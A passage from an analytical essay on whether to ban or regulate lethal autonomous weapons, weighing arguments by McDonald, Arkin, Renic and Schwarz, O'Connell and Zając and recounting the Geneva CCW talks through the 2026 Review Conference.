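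McDonald describes another harm, which affects people who are not targets even when no mistakes are made. Precise killing exposes fewer civilians to direct violence but makes it harder for civilians to judge whether they are in danger. A family can flee an advancing army, but it may not know that the man next door is on a target list. McDonald adds that stricter obedience to the law of war might encourage states to fight this way more often. Autonomous weapons with secret targeting criteria would probably make the danger even harder for civilians to judge.

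In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the idea that emotion is what makes soldiers dangerous. They point out that some of the worst killing in history was orderly and bureaucratic. They argue that autonomous weapons would make killing more systematic, and that systematic killing reduces its targets to objects and erodes the moral judgement of the people who run it. McDonald's history offers some support. He quotes an Argentine general who planned to kill 25,000 subversives and 20,000 sympathisers and expected to "make 5,000 mistakes". He also describes how American special forces in Iraq reorganised their raids so that each one produced intelligence for the next, which he compares to a violent form of social science.

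Yet McDonald also thinks bureaucracy can restrain killing. Procedures allowed American lawyers to block attacks, as Johnson did, and McDonald thought the American process more open to challenge than the small ministerial meeting that preceded Britain's killing of Reyaad Khan. Systematic killing is therefore most dangerous where nobody inside the system can stop it, and automation would remove some of the people who could. *What Is War For?* (2023) contrasts the hope of eliminating war with the view that war is a permanent problem to manage, and treats management as a necessary step towards elimination. This outlook is compatible with concern about procedure, but it does not commit McDonald to accepting or rejecting autonomous weapons.

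Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the most direct moral case for building autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he compares them with real soldiers, citing a US Army survey of troops who had served in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported mistreating them. Arkin argues that a robot would feel no anger or desire for revenge. It would not need to shoot first to save itself, so it could wait until it was surer of its target, and it might also report crimes by the soldiers around it. He has worked on software that would block a robot from firing unless the attack satisfied the law of war and the rules of engagement. He claims that such machines might eventually behave better than people do, but not that they would be perfect.

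Renic and Schwarz would reply that a calm machine can carry out an unlawful policy as effectively as a lawful one. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a robot would do so only if its makers had built it to. A machine's lack of fear and anger also would not stop its classifier from mistaking civilians for fighters. But human soldiers face the same unfavourable odds when fighters are rare, and fear makes their judgement worse. If a robot can risk waiting at a checkpoint when a frightened soldier cannot, it may gather the independent information that the human approver lacked.

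Experiments could therefore test part of Arkin's claim. A fair trial would compare machines with trained soldiers in places where fighters hide among civilians, because good results against tanks in open desert would be very weak evidence of how the machines would perform in the district with 100 combatants.

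## Whether to ban or regulate autonomous weapons

A trial could show how often a weapon mistakes civilians for fighters, but not how many mistakes are acceptable or who should decide. Campaigners and many states want a treaty that sets the same limits for everyone. Several military powers would rather have each government apply the existing law of war to its own weapons.

### The case for a treaty

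The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Its website carries *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, its statement on the November 2026 talks, and a petition for a treaty "banning killer robots". The Campaign's policy is narrower. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control, and would allow others under rules that preserve human control. Under this policy, a navy could probably keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

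Besides the accountability gap and the dignity argument, supporters of a treaty worry about the effects of many armed forces owning such weapons. A UN resolution quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* lists an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for going to war and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Testing weapons one at a time would not reveal these dangers, since an arms race could happen even if every weapon passed.

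The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell set out the legal case for a ban in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023). She says ban supporters think using these weapons is already unlawful and immoral, and want an express prohibition mainly to educate people and publicise the danger. Their leading concern is the "black box" problem. Programmers cannot know what an AI-equipped weapon will learn, so they cannot know whether its use will violate the right to life once an army deploys it. Even if they could, O'Connell adds, mechanised killing would still offend human dignity.

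Like Sparrow's argument, this argument is much weaker against a munition that follows a fixed rule. The claim that the weapons are already unlawful is also awkward for a campaign that wants a new treaty, because governments that disagree can ask why another ban is needed. O'Connell's supporters could answer that states have often written down rules they thought already existed so that nobody could claim not to know them.

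### What the two-tier approach would prohibit

Secretary-General António Guterres used the language of the two-tier approach when he asked states for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The Campaign's policy also has two tiers, so the argument is largely about which weapons belong in the first tier.

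Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit their targets, the area and time in which they operate, and their use near civilians, and would require human supervision. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of an algorithm making life-and-death decisions.

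A more cautious version of the two-tier approach would prohibit only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully. Armed forces are already forbidden to use such weapons, so the prohibition would clarify the law without taking away anything they are entitled to have. Governments that support the two-tier approach can still disagree about almost every weapon in production.

The munition that killed the farmer in the valley shows how much depends on the second tier. It was searching for a rocket launcher, so a ban on targeting people would probably not cover it, even though four people died. The Red Cross's restrictions might have saved them by barring the colonel from letting the munition search a road that civilians were using. The cautious version would have let her launch it if she reasonably believed the attack was lawful.

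Neither a ban nor regulation of autonomous weapons would necessarily cover software that recommends people as targets, since a person still approves each strike. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could even encourage armies to have a person approve strikes only as a formality.

### Existing law and national reviews

The United States argued against a ban in a paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018. It said that automated target identification could help commanders hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, and that self-deactivating weapons would leave fewer live explosives behind. It wanted states to encourage such technology instead of stigmatising it. Its own policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In November 2026 American diplomats proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to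 NPR.

Governments that take this view rely heavily on weapons reviews. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

A state that reviews its own weapon has a stake in the outcome, though, and Article 36 does not require it to publish anything. A software update may also change the weapon after it has passed review. Dan Kuwali, a Malawian brigadier general and legal scholar, wants governments to make their review procedures transparent and to hold people accountable when a review fails. He also calls for a binding treaty in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, so he evidently does not think stronger reviews can replace one.

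The philosopher Maciek Zając offers a fuller defence of testing in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*. He thinks people who would permit autonomous weapons have to show that the weapons can comply with the law of war. This burden is heavy for any particular model and requires realistic tests in the environment where an army means to use it. Zając suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail, and that all of them might for a time.

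But Zając finds it easy to refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law, since one counterexample is enough. He describes an uncrewed fighter that attacks aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Everyone flying there is either friendly or an enemy combatant, and the crew of a modern fighter can surrender only by bailing out. If the uncrewed fighter stays in the zone and attacks only enemy planes, Zając sees no reason to expect it to break the law.

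McDonald puts the burden of proof for other objections on those who want a ban. He argues that governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and that asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a potentially decisive weapon puts their people at risk. In his view, a good reason for asking this of them must appeal to widely shared values and apply to other kinds of weapon. By this standard, he takes the danger to nuclear stability seriously, but thinks it calls for limits on particular weapons. He doubts that a treaty would stop terrorists or dictators who already ignore the law.

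The fighter example is an argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but it is much weaker against the Campaign's present policy, which would allow some weapons that attack objects. Zając's argument about national defence also has a gap, because although giving up a weapon is dangerous when an enemy keeps it, both sides may be safer if they give it up together. The weight of the burden should therefore depend on who would join the treaty and whether anyone could catch them cheating. Both points raise difficulties for supporters of a ban.

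### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States began discussing autonomous weapons at informal meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. They created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the existing law of war applies to these weapons and that responsibility stays with people. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

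The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This keeps the main military powers in the talks and makes them likely to accept any text the parties adopt. It also gives a state that prefers the status quo no reason to compromise.

The group's 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows for the difference between a ship's missile defences and a munition searching a town, but it may also let the state using the weapon decide how much control the situation requires. American policy refers to judgement but not control. The colonel exercised judgement before the launch but may have had little control after it, so a text that left out "control" would place fewer requirements on her.

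On 5 September 2026 the group, in discussions led by the Netherlands, agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which wants binding rules, calls the group's report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) and blames American and Russian edits.

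Supporters of a treaty have won large majorities in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto. Computer Weekly reported a vote of 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, on an Austrian-led resolution in November 2023. The vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with eight abstentions. In the latest vote, in October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

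These resolutions are not binding, and a state that votes for one does not necessarily support a treaty. The 2025 text asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". Halfway through the Seventh Review Conference, the Campaign counted far fewer supporters of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

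### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Løvold describes how the instructions for future talks changed during the week:

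| Stage | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
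| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russian diplomats reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The final decision gives states until 2028 and does not settle whether the result will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favorably. The Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" removed the two-tier approach itself, although states could still restore it if Russia and the United States agree.

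### McDonald on common standards

McDonald's argument closest to this debate is in his 2018 paper on armed drones in the European Union. The paper does not discuss autonomous weapons, the Campaign or the CCW, so it is not evidence that he belongs to any of these camps.

McDonald doubted that EU members would soon adopt the common standard on armed drones that the European Parliament and civil society groups wanted. Many members had no military drones, or were unlikely to use them in the ways that troubled campaigners, so their interest was largely diplomatic. Countries that terrorists had attacked might read the law more permissively. Each government also had its own arrangements for sharing intelligence and was unlikely to change them to suit a drone policy.

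McDonald nevertheless saw value in open debate and in national positions moving closer together, even if they never fully converged. The EU already lets states with different laws and foreign policies work together, and he presented this pluralism as either a step towards a common standard or an acceptable end in itself. He suggested that members that had used military drones, or planned to, could first reach an understanding among themselves that might become the basis of a wider European position. Governments could also publish more about their practices, for example in open registers of their agreements with partner states.

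Some of this depends on features of drones that autonomous weapons may lack. American drone crews depended on the satellite link at Ramstein, and McDonald points out that host states keep the right to decide which operations are run from their territory. Campaigners knew where the base was, and the Yemeni families could bring a case about it. A munition that finds its own target needs no permanent link, so the host state loses some of its influence. Autonomy is also largely a matter of software. As with the South Korean turret, no one can tell from the hardware whether a weapon waits for a person's approval, and a state could change that overnight.

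That makes both published commitments and a treaty harder to check. Governments could still count airframes, control exports of components and demand records after a strike, but none of these measures would reliably reveal what the software does unless the state that owns it cooperates.

The institutions also differ. EU members share a parliament and a defence fund, and all of them belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court can rule against them. The CCW's parties include enemies who have no common court and are unlikely to show each other their targeting software. McDonald thought a common standard looked distant even within the EU, so the CCW seems unlikely to reach one sooner. His proposal to start with the users seems particularly hard to apply there, because the United States, Russia and Israel are among the leading developers of these weapons and want the fewest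 rules.

McDonald's argument for the value of debate applies better to the talks. After twelve years, states with very different interests have agreed on principles and a definition, which will be useful to anyone who later drafts a treaty. But he recommended that governments explain what their armed forces do, and diplomats can argue for years over the words "negotiate" and "elaborate" without disclosing that.

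Supporters of a ban have a strong argument that armies will not wait for a policy of gradual convergence to work. While governments compare positions, the first states to use the weapons set the norm that others adopt. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, and that she expected them to spread.

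McDonald's paper gives an example of states acting before they have agreed on the rules. He writes that state practice since the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggests that states may lawfully use force in self-defence against armed groups in another country, even when that country is not responsible for the attack. Some still dispute this reading of the law. The United States had been striking such groups for about fifteen years by the time EU members were discussing a common position on drones.

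The reply is less convincing as an argument for a particular treaty, because states that stay outside it can keep setting the standard. Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) also negotiated them elsewhere after failing to reach consensus. Both treaties ban the weapons outright and have led many states to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Lithuania has since left the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Zając would expect governments that fear invasion to leave such treaties.

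A treaty without the main military powers would also divide allies. If Belgium joined and the United States did not, a Belgian officer in a coalition might have to decide whether she could lawfully share a rocket launcher's location, knowing that an American autonomous weapon would search for it.
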